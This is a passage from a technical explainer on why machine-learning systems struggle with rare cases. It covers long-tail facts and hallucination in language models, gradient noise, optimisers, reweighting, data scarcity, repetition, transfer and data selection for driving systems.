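Zhou and colleagues first studied a linear model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer. Each training example contains a few features, and some features appear only once in the dataset. Under their assumptions, most examples contain at most one rare feature. Once the model has learned the common features, the rest of an example's label must come from the rare one. They proved that the model can then handle inputs that combine several rare features, even if no training example combined them. The extra squared error is at most about the variance of the label noise times the number of rare features.

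Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 as the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on new combinations that included a 9. A network that took all three images as a single input did much worse. In another test, they included characters that each appeared once in training. The network that processed images separately could add up inputs with two such characters, but only if it had memorised the training data. When a strong penalty on large parameters prevented it from memorising the data, it failed on these inputs.

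One example of each rare condition might be enough for the detector if each condition has its own separate effect. This finding does not help when the conditions interact. The experiments also used tasks that the engineers already knew how to split into parts.

### Rare facts in language models

For language models, the rare cases include facts that few training documents mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. When the team trained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell, so the documents themselves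 seem to have improved accuracy.

Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with few relevant documents. That estimate applies to the models and training methods of the time. In late 2025, Google reported that, without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55%. The questions are hard for reasons besides rarity, so the scores don't directly test the estimate.

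Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied how two open language models, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, represent relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The models consistently represented a relation in a simple, linear form once its subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times in the training data. A model may recall a fact without this representation, but the result suggests that it is much too generous to assume that language models of this size learn a fact after seeing it once. How well training uses the few examples it has is a separate problem, which involves noise in the gradients.

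### Singletons and false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues used the Good–Turing argument to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can learn it only from the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, the missing mass is also about 20%, so about one in five questions from the same source concerns someone whose birthday never appeared. A model that gives a date anyway is almost certain to be wrong, because only one day in 365 is right.

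Their theorem states that a model's rate of false answers is at least the share of singletons, minus some small terms and the model's miscalibration, which is how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. The singletons show how many facts the text lacks, but they are not necessarily the facts that the model gets wrong. The theorem applies to base models, which have learned only to imitate text, and to arbitrary facts. It does not apply to questions that a model can answer by reasoning from other facts.

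Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of this bound, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on small models and artificial data. The models made more false statements when a larger share of facts appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced false statements by up to 40%. Both results agree with the bound, but neither shows how much of the error in large commercial models comes from facts that appear only once.

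### Retrieval and abstention

Instead of storing every fact in its parameters, a system can use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and basing the answer on what it finds. Kandpal and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the effect of rarity, because the system then has to find only one document containing a fact, rather than see many in its training data. Retrieval fails if no document contains the fact, or if the search returns the wrong one.

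The system can also abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a table of known answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else never makes a false statement. They argue that errors persist partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a model scores better by guessing. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and an answer with a 50% chance of being right loses 1 point on average.

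OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models on the original SimpleQA questions, and the newer one abstained more and made far fewer errors while answering almost as many questions correctly. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. It still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so it often failed to abstain when it lacked a fact.

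## Why training learns too little from the rare cases it has

A network can fail on a rare case even when its training data contain examples of it. Common cases largely determine how training changes the parameters, and the noise they produce can hide the effect of a few rare examples.

### Gradient descent on an average loss

Engineers usually fit neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At each step, the computer draws a small random batch of training examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a short way, set by the step size, in the direction that lowers the loss. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, but much of the noise cancels over many steps.

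Training averages the gradients across examples, so a kind of case with probability p gets a weight of only p. If one image in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road, only about one batch of 256 images in 390 contains one. Missing every such person adds only about p to the average loss, so training does little to correct the failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Driving The Long Tail* that the failure will still recur whenever a similar scene does.

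Rare cases are slow to learn even without noise. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem. Each kind of case has its own parameter w and a loss of w²/2, so the best value of w is zero. A step of gradient descent on the average loss multiplies w by 1 − ηp, where η is the step size and p is that kind's share of the data. If η is too large, the parameter for the most common kind becomes unstable. If that kind makes up half the data and η is 2, gradient descent learns it in one step, but takes about 35,000 steps to halve w for a kind that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

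The same thing happened in real networks. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 rare classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits, so that half of all the images belonged to rare classes. They used the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise from random batches. Gradient descent barely reduced the loss on the rare half of the training images. Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, reduced the loss on both halves. However, gradient descent also learns rare classes quickly when the inputs have almost no features in common.

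### The curse-of-rarity theorem

Random batches add noise to this slow progress. Liu and Feng formalized their "curse of rarity" by comparing two ways of estimating the gradient.

Let Y be the gradient that a random example gives for one parameter, and p the probability of a rare, safety-critical event. Ordinary training adds up Y over n examples and divides by n. The alternative sets Y to zero for every ordinary example and still divides by n, so it uses only the rare events. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

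- The gradients of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so both estimators have the same average, μ.
- The squared gradient is as large, on average, for rare events as for all examples.

The ordinary estimator has variance (E[Y²] − μ²)/n, where E[Y²] is the average squared gradient, and the rare-only estimator has variance (p·E[Y²] − μ²)/n. The ordinary variance is therefore at least 1/p times the rare-only variance.

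Liu and Feng define the rarity of an event as r = −log₁₀(p), which makes this factor 10^r, and they describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. Because r is a logarithm, exponential growth in r is growth in proportion to 1/p, so the factor is ten times larger for an event that is ten times rarer.

Rarer events can be harder to learn from even if the noise doesn't grow. Suppose every rare event has a gradient of 1, and ordinary examples have +1 or −1 at random. As the events become rarer, the variance of the ordinary estimator stays near 1/n, but the average gradient, p, shrinks. Ordinary training then needs about 1/p² examples before the noise is no larger than the average gradient, while the rare-only estimator needs about 1/p. For p = 1/100,000, that is 10 billion examples against 100,000. Liu and Feng's claim about growing variance holds only if the rare-only variance doesn't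 shrink in proportion to p, and in this example it does.

In ordinary supervised training, the two assumptions are unlikely to hold at the same time. Liu and Feng argue that the squared gradients are closest to equal at the start, when the parameters are random. But the network is then learning mostly from ordinary images, so their gradients don't cancel. They may cancel once the network handles ordinary images well, but by then they are also small. If they are a hundredth of the size of the gradients from rare events, the factor for p = 1/100,000 falls from 100,000 to about 11.

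Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The first fits their application well because they train a model to make simulated vehicles drive dangerously, and ordinary driving contains almost no information about how to do that. The rare-only estimator also requires engineers to know which events are critical, which Liu and Feng describe as a hard problem in itself.

### Signal and noise with ambiguous labels

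Gradients from ordinary cases can stay large late in training if a situation has several right answers. A driver can safely pass an obstacle on either side, but a recording shows only one choice. Even if a network already gives both choices the correct probability, training on each new recording moves its parameters towards the choice shown.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, executives at the driving-technology company Mobileye, analyse this effect in a second post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). They build a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Ninety percent of the training examples are variations on one common scene, each labelled by a coin toss. The other 10% are rare scenes, which have fixed labels and occur with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. Training uses one example per step.

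After T steps, a rare scene with probability p has appeared about pT times. It moves the parameters in the same direction each time, so the signal grows as pT. The common scenes move them back and forth at random, and the total effect of such a random walk grows as √T. In a d-dimensional input, only about 1/√d of each random movement lies along the one direction that matters for the rare scene, so the noise grows as √(T/d). The signal is at least as large as the noise when

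T ≥ 1/(d·p²),

ignoring constant factors. With p = 10^−6 and d = 1,000, this takes a billion steps. The scene first appears after about a million steps on average, and has appeared about 1,000 times by the time the network learns it. A scene ten times rarer takes 100 times as many steps.

High dimension helps here by spreading the noise over more directions. If p is above 1/d, the formula gives fewer steps than it takes to see the scene once, and noise is no longer the obstacle. When d is 1,000, the argument therefore applies only to scenes rarer than about one in 1,000.

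Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive a learning curve by assuming that the network fails on every scene too rare to satisfy the formula. The error then falls as T^(−(z−1)/(2z)), where z is the Zipf exponent. This exponent is half of (z − 1)/z, the coverage exponent for a learner that needs to see each kind only once.

| Zipf exponent z | Coverage exponent | Exponent with noise | Extra data for a tenth of the error, coverage | The same with noise |
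|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied gradient descent without noise on a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. For z above 1, the error fell as a power law in the number of steps, with exactly the coverage exponent. Slow progress on rare tokens was enough to produce this power law, even though every step used the full dataset.

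### Weaknesses of the signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe their result as a rigorous proof, but the appendix estimates only orders of magnitude for one artificial network. They also call the limits "information-theoretic", which seems wrong because the limits come from the training method. The rare scenes in their construction have fixed labels, so a program that stored every example would learn each scene the first time it appeared.

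The noise may also be temporary. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that their network can represent the right answers with hidden units that respond to a group of rare scenes and are off for the common scene. A ReLU unit that is off receives no gradient, so once the units have specialised this way, the common scene no longer disturbs them. The post doesn't calculate how long training takes to reach that state. It conjectures that noise does more harm in deeper networks, but those networks might also separate rare scenes from common ones sooner.

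Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a mistake when they compare their formula with real data. They write that the "Chinchilla law" has a data exponent below 0.1, and that their formula gives 0.1 for z = 1.25. But Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the Chinchilla exponent at 0.28, and *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted it at 0.366. The value below 0.1 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose fit had no floor.

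This mistake greatly inflates the estimate of how much data is needed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that reducing an error from 10^−2 to 10^−4 takes 10^20 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.28 it takes about 14 million times as much, and with 0.366 about 290,000 times. Their formula gives these two exponents when z is about 2.3 and 3.7, which implies far lighter tails than those of word frequencies. The coverage formula gives them when z is only 1.4 and 1.6. The Chinchilla fits are therefore no reason to prefer the noise explanation to simple coverage.

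Even the corrected factors may not apply to driving errors. The Chinchilla formula describes a language model's loss, which differs from an error rate. For example, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51, but makes no errors if it always picks the most likely answer. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the measurements. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the part of its loss that depends on data was still about 0.15 according to the formula. Nobody has measured whether the same power law holds down to 10^−4.

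Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presents the two posts as the scientific background to Meteor and Genario, two of the company's tools for handling rare cases. In slides for investors, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz list the long tail and shortcut learning as problems with end-to-end learning, the approach they attribute to Tesla. The 1/p² rule is still plausible wherever noise from common cases reaches the parameters needed for a rare case, but the posts are weak evidence about how fast real driving systems improve.

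### Other optimisers

The argument also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers of language models usually use other optimisers. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, including parameters that affect only rare cases.

Kunstner and Bach calculated how much this helps when word frequencies follow Zipf's law with z = 1. By their formulas, reducing the error to a tenth with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes roughly 5,700 steps of gradient descent but about 210 of sign descent. When z is above 1, sign descent does worse than gradient descent for large vocabularies, because the number of steps it needs still grows with the vocabulary, while gradient descent's does not. These results are for a linear model without noise. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) includes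 noise and shows that sign descent improves faster than gradient descent where noise is the main obstacle. The paper conjectures the same for Adam, based on a heuristic analysis and an experiment.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of over 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, following a power law. With every optimiser, the model soon answered questions about the people who appeared most often almost perfectly. It learned little about rare people with gradient descent, more with Adam and most with Muon, a newer optimiser. Muon splits the update to each table of parameters into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so the directions that correspond to common facts no longer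 dominate.

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another artificial task. Muon and a version of Adam did equally well when all items were equally common, but the Adam version became much less accurate as the frequencies grew more unequal. In both artificial tasks, how much the network learned from the same rare examples depended heavily on the training method, though neither optimiser can help with a fact that is absent from the data.

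### Resampling and loss reweighting

Engineers can also make rare examples count for more by resampling, which means drawing them more often than they occur or discarding many of the common ones. Raising a case's share of the training examples from one in a million to 1% would remove the noise problem described by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, because 1% is well above 1/d, which is 0.1% for d = 1,000.

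Resampling, however, does not create new examples. If a million images include ten of a person lying in the road, making those ten account for 1% of a million training draws means showing each one about 1,000 times. The network may then memorise details of those ten images, such as the particular coats and stretches of asphalt. Discarding ordinary images until the ten make up 1% would leave only 990 ordinary ones, and the detector would lose most of what it needs for ordinary streets.

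In loss reweighting, engineers leave the sampling unchanged and multiply the loss on rare examples by a constant. This changes the average gradient in the same way as drawing them more often, but the individual steps vary more. With a weight of 1,000 and batches of 256, most batches contain no rare image, and when one does appear, its loss is weighted almost four times as heavily as the other 255 together. Engineers may have to reduce the step size to keep training stable, which slows learning on everything else.

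Kunstner and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight could improve the training of networks by stochastic gradient descent. They don't consider it a complete solution, because the network then no longer minimises the average loss on the data as they occur. The weights also matter less once a flexible network fits all its training examples. Multiplying a loss of nearly zero by 1,000 still leaves it nearly zero, even if the network fails on new cases of the same kind.

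Liu and Feng think existing rebalancing methods can handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while imbalances in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one. The 1,000-to-one figure comes from a 2019 survey and is not a theoretical limit, but the gap is large.

Both methods also amplify wrong labels. Suppose the label "person lying in the road" is on ten real examples and ten ordinary images that people labelled by mistake. Multiplying the weight of that label by 1,000 increases the influence of the mistakes as much as that of the real examples. In a common class with 100,000 correct images, the same ten mistakes would hardly matter.

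### Logit adjustment

A network that sorts images into classes gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Part of the score reflects how common the class is, and part reflects the evidence in the image. Logit adjustment removes the first part by subtracting ln(π) from each score, where π is the share of the class in the training data. Engineers can do this after training, without changing any parameters, or they can add ln(π) to the scores during training and leave it out when they use the network.

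Suppose a detector has two classes, and one of them, people lying in the road, makes up one in 100,000 examples. If the detector gives a dark shape a 2% chance of being a person lying in the road, it would normally choose the other class. But 2% is about 2,000 times the usual rate, so the image contains strong evidence of a person. The adjustment treats both classes as equally common, which raises the probability to 99.95%.

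A full adjustment can cause many false alarms, because the detector then reports a person whenever the original probability exceeds one in 100,000. If 1% of ordinary images pass that threshold, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms per million images to find at most ten or so people. Engineers can subtract a smaller amount, or choose the threshold based on how bad each mistake is. If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should report a person whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%.

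Logit adjustment works only if the network's scores already separate the rare cases from the others. A network that has learned nothing about people lying down gives them the same scores as empty roads, so the adjustment raises both equally. The method also requires the rare kind to have its own label. Li and colleagues distinguish rare classes from atypical examples within a class, and in a dataset labelled only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", a person lying in the road is an atypical example of a common class. Adjusting the score for "pedestrian" would do little for this case in particular.

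### Worst-group training

Worst-group training minimizes the average loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples. Engineers divide the training data into groups, such as people standing and people lying down, and during training the computer raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss. The detector that misses every person lying in the road has a low average error, but its error on that group is 100%, so training concentrates on the group however rare it is.

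The method works less well with flexible networks, because a network that fits all its training examples has almost no loss on any group, so the groups' losses no longer differ. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019. They got much better accuracy on the worst groups by also strongly penalising large parameters or stopping training early, which both keep the network from memorising the smallest groups.

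The choice of groups also matters. If one group consists of blurred night images that even people can't label reliably, its loss will stay high whatever the network learns, and training may concentrate on that group anyway. Subtracting an estimate of each group's lowest attainable loss would correct this, but that loss is hard to estimate for a group with ten examples.

In the extreme case, every example is its own group, which is how Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe boosting. This older method trains a series of models, each of which gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In the classic version, AdaBoost, if a model has a 10% error, the examples it gets wrong grow ninefold in weight relative to those it gets right. An example that five such models in a row get wrong gains a factor of about 59,000 over one that all five get right.

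Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a single mislabelled example can derail this process. Mislabelled examples can also far outnumber rare ones. If a million images include ten of people lying in the road, and 1% of the labels are wrong, there are 10,000 mislabelled images and only ten of the rare case. A detector that has learned the ordinary cases has a high loss on both, so a method that selects examples only by their loss would mostly select mislabelled ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal, scenario boosting, avoids this by averaging the loss over many variations of a named scenario.

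A case's loss also doesn't fully indicate how dangerous it is. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAIL* that a rare movement may be easy to predict and a common one very dangerous. Their system for predicting the paths of road users selects difficult cases by prediction error, collision risk and complexity of movement. At best, it reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by 28.8% compared with earlier methods, with competitive accuracy overall. Many earlier methods had become more accurate on rare paths but less accurate on common ones. This result doesn't establish how well the system handles an event that happens once in 100,000 cases, which is far rarer than the hardest 1%.

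### Shortcut learning

A network can reach a low average loss by using a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't cause it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a driving system that decides whether to stop or go by watching the surrounding drivers instead of looking for the reason they stop.

Suppose copying the car in front gives the right answer at 99.9% of junctions. Once the network has learned this rule, the examples where it works have little loss left, so they no longer teach the network what a red light means. Only the remaining 0.1% do, and because these examples are rare, learning from them is slow and noisy, as described above. On an empty road at night there is no car to copy, so the system may fail at a junction that a person would find easy.

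Reweighting can help if engineers identify the examples where the shortcut fails and treat them as a group, but it can also create new shortcuts. If all ten images of people lying in the road come from the same test track, giving them 1,000 times the weight strongly rewards a network for recognising that track's asphalt. If a shortcut works on every training example, there are no counterexamples to reweight, and only data from outside the training set can show that the shortcut is wrong.

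## Stretching limited data: reuse, transfer, search and simulation

When random sampling supplies too few examples, engineers can collect more data, make fuller use of what they have, borrow from other tasks or make artificial examples. The amount of data that exists limits how far collection alone can go.

### How much data exists

Text is the most plentiful kind of training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the public stock of human-written text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already includes a factor of 2 to 5 for reusing text, so the amount of distinct text is probably nearer 100 trillion tokens. The language model GPT-2 used fewer than 10 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Larger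 Datasets Can Be Repeated More*).

Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. About 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power during training, but many developers train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, the stock would run out in 2027, according to the forecast.

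In 2022 the same team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It changed its estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that models could learn from repeated text. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, the institute that published the forecast, considers it plausible that developers will exhaust general public text before 2027, but still expects them to find enough training data by adding images, video and text written by models.

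Robotics has far less data. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and people handling objects, an unusually large collection for the field. At 30 tokens per second of video, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues use, this is about 29 billion tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the stock of text.

The number of patients limits how much data can be collected on a rare disease. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 patients worldwide and ten in a country of 10 million people. Stéphanie Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found in 2020 that about 85% of the rare diseases they analysed were rarer than this.

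### Repeating the same data

The cheapest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023, in about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a formula in which R passes over n tokens are worth as much as a single pass over

n·(1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/15.4)))

tokens of fresh text.

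| Passes over the data | Equivalent amount of fresh data |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. But the formula gives the same factor for small and large datasets, which Yan and colleagues show is wrong, at least in simple models.

In linear regression on n examples with noisy labels, a single pass through the data with a constant step size leaves an error of roughly log(n)/n, because the steps must be large enough to reach the answer but small enough to average out the noise. Repeated passes allow smaller steps, which bring the error down to about 1/n. More passes can't reduce it further, since the noise in the labels is the same on every pass. Repetition can thus reduce the error by a factor of about log n, which grows with the size of the dataset.

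Their analysis of data that follow Zipf's law gives a more intuitive reason. Suppose that the feature at rank k appears with probability proportional to k^(−z), and that each appearance closes a share of the model's remaining error proportional to k^(−b). The dataset contains features up to a rank of about n^(1/z). After R passes, the model has learned those up to a rank of about (Rn)^(1/(z+b)). More passes stop helping once the model has learned every feature that the data contain, which happens when

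R ≈ n^(b/z).

In a simulation with z = 3.5 and b = 1, the measured exponent was 0.279, close to the predicted 2/7. At that exponent, ten times as much data allows about 1.9 times as many useful passes.

Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared the results with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. With a billion tokens, repeated data fell to three quarters of the value of fresh data after about five passes. This number of passes rose slowly, with the logarithm of dataset size. The datasets covered only a factor of ten, so the trend may not extend to trillions of tokens. The logarithmic growth in the regression theory also depends on a constant step size. If the step size shrinks during training, as it usually does in practice, the benefit of repetition in that theory has an upper limit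 that doesn't grow with the dataset.

### Fixed data and ample computing power

Too many passes over the same text can make a model worse, because it starts to fit chance patterns in that text. Muennighoff's formula cannot represent this effect, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that his team removed most of the runs that showed it before fitting the formula. Kim and Kotha's team asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing power.

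With standard settings, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually raised the loss. The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so works like the penalty on large parameters described earlier. The largest models did best with more than 30 times the usual amount. When weight decay, step size and number of passes were all tuned for each model size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

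Ensembling (training several models separately and averaging their outputs) worked better than training one larger model. Kim and colleagues extended their fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss each method could reach.

| Method, with 200 million training tokens | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, each tuned to work alone | 3.34 |
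| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, tuned to work together | 3.27 |

One explanation is that a single network tends to rely on one of several features that would each give the right answer. Networks trained from different random starting points rely on different features, so an ensemble can use them all. Combining larger models with larger ensembles gave the best result. The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match it.

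Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. In another test, several passes over 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, combined with ensembling, beat one ordinary pass over 73 billion tokens.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found the same pattern with 100 million tokens. They started from a formula that adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla loss:

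penalty = P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/n^γ)^κ,

where N is the number of parameters and the other letters are fitted constants. The penalty is zero for a single pass. It grows with more passes and larger models and shrinks with more distinct data. When they fitted this formula to runs with fixed settings, it predicted that spending more than about 10^19 arithmetic operations would raise the loss.

Much of the problem came from keeping the settings fixed. In the experiments, the best weight decay rose by about 58% when the number of passes doubled and fell by almost half when the amount of distinct data doubled. Adjusting the settings accordingly and ensembling brought the loss to 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20, while the older method never got below 3.35.

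Both studies used tiny datasets. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used, and they only extrapolated their gains to larger amounts. Still, the two teams used different optimisers and different web text and reached similar conclusions, so ordinary training settings probably waste information when data are scarce. According to the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws*, the best balance shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes as data become more expensive.

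Engineers who know a symmetry of the task can also use data augmentation, which changes each example a little on every pass. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) tested this on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Over 100 passes, networks with augmentation followed the same power law as networks trained once on fresh data, while networks without it stopped following that law. Networks with the symmetry built in did better still, and their lead grew with computing power.

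### Transfer from broad pretraining

Engineers with little data can start from a network that someone else has trained on a large, general dataset (pretraining), then train it briefly on their own examples (fine-tuning). If the network already detects useful features, such as limbs, wheels and wet surfaces, it has much less left to learn. Fitting 1,000 new parameters on top of fixed features, instead of a billion from scratch, lowers the counting bound from 1.1 trillion examples to 1.1 million. The bound is very loose in both cases, but the reduction shows why transfer can help so much.

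Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in 2021 by pretraining networks on ordinary text and fine-tuning them on computer code. They expressed the value of pretraining as the amount of extra code that would have had the same effect, and found that it was proportional to

F^0.18·N^0.38,

where F is the amount of code used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. With ten times as much code, the value of pretraining relative to the code itself falls by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining therefore matters most when the new task has little data, which is the usual situation with rare cases. A tenfold larger model makes the same pretraining worth 2.4 times as much.

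### Reasoning about unseen cases

An event can be rare on the road but common in writing and photographs. A driver who has never seen a piano on a motorway still knows that it is heavy and won't move. A general model has learned the same facts from text, and may be able to recognise the piano, recall those facts and work out that the car should stop. Each step uses common knowledge, even if no recording contains the whole scene. This is the best argument for expecting general models to handle cases absent from driving data, and it resembles the experiments of Zhou and colleagues on combining features seen once.

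Some recent driving tests support it. In 2025 Waymo released a dataset of 4,021 short recordings of scenes that each occur less than 0.03% of the time. People rated possible paths for the car in these scenes on a scale up to 10. Luke Rowe and colleagues trained a general vision-and-language model with 3 billion parameters on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. Before final training on human ratings, the model scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the human drivers. The finished model came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

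NVIDIA tested explicit reasoning in its driving model Alpamayo-R1, also in 2025. The model writes a short explanation of the causes behind a decision before it plans a path. On difficult scenes, its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that wrote no explanation.

Neither test shows that a model can handle a kind of case it has never seen, because both teams trained on difficult scenes from similar sources. A frequency of 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, is also much higher than that of a one-in-a-million combination of conditions. The Waymo scores compare a few seconds of planned movement with paths that people rated in advance, so they don't measure what happens when an early mistake puts the car somewhere unexpected.

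General models also do worse on concepts that are rare in their pretraining data. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues (2024) compared 34 models that connect images with text, and counted how often each concept appeared there. Accuracy on a concept rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in its frequency. A model that seems to recognise something without being given any examples may therefore have seen many during pretraining, and may be much worse at recognising things that are rare on the internet.

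A convincing explanation is also weak evidence that a model has understood the scene. In 2025, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested 12 vision-and-language models on questions about driving. When they degraded or removed the images, the models often still gave plausible answers, based on general knowledge and clues in the wording of the question. Answering this way would be especially dangerous in a rare scene, where the usual answer is more likely to be wrong.

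The models in these studies are at least a year old, and newer ones reason better, but better reasoning doesn't help if the vision system fails to detect a person in the road. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to remove every example of a chosen kind of scene from the fine-tuning data, then measure how the complete system drives in such scenes. Even then, some doubt would remain about whether the pretraining data included them, because those data are too large to check completely.

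### Searching logs and selecting examples

A company with a large fleet may already have recorded the rare cases it needs. Suppose its logs contain 100 million images, of which 1,000 show a person lying in the road. Labelling them all would be far too expensive. If a search program flags 90% of those 1,000 images and 0.1% of the rest, it returns 900 useful images among about 100,000 irrelevant ones. People then have to check about 101,000 images instead of 100 million.

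The 100 images that the program missed are probably not typical. A search finds scenes that resemble the query or the known examples, so it is most likely to miss people in unusual positions or under a blanket. Engineers can look for these misses by checking a random sample of the images the program did not flag, but only about one in a million of those shows a person lying down, so they would have to check about 3 million for a 95% chance of finding even one.

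Choosing examples can also help with ordinary learning, because most random examples improve a trained model only a little. Suppose two classes lie on either side of an unknown point on a line from 0 to 1. With 1,000 random labelled examples, the gap between the two examples on either side of this point is about 0.002 wide on average. An engineer who always asks for the label at the middle of the remaining gap gets the same precision from nine examples.

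Ben Sorscher and colleagues developed this idea for existing datasets in 2022. They proved for a simple model that error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, rather than as a power law, given a good enough measure of which examples are informative. Keeping the hard examples works best when data is plentiful. When data is scarce, the easy ones are more useful because the model hasn't yet learned the basic pattern. In practice, the team could discard about 20% of the ImageNet photographs without losing accuracy, which is useful but far from an exponential improvement.

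Companies have since applied data selection to web text. Datology AI reports that models trained on its selected text reached competitive accuracy in several languages with 4 to 10 times less computation than strong public models. An independent comparison would be better evidence, because the company sells data selection and its co-founder Ari Morcos was one of Sorscher's co-authors. The reported accuracy is also an average, which a filter that removes odd-looking documents could improve even while deleting the only mention of a rare fact.

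### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's scenario boosting combines search with retraining. It works like worst-group training, except that the groups are scenarios that a program can describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". In symbols, training minimises

the maximum over scenarios s of the average loss on G(s),

where G(s) is a source of many variations of scenario s.

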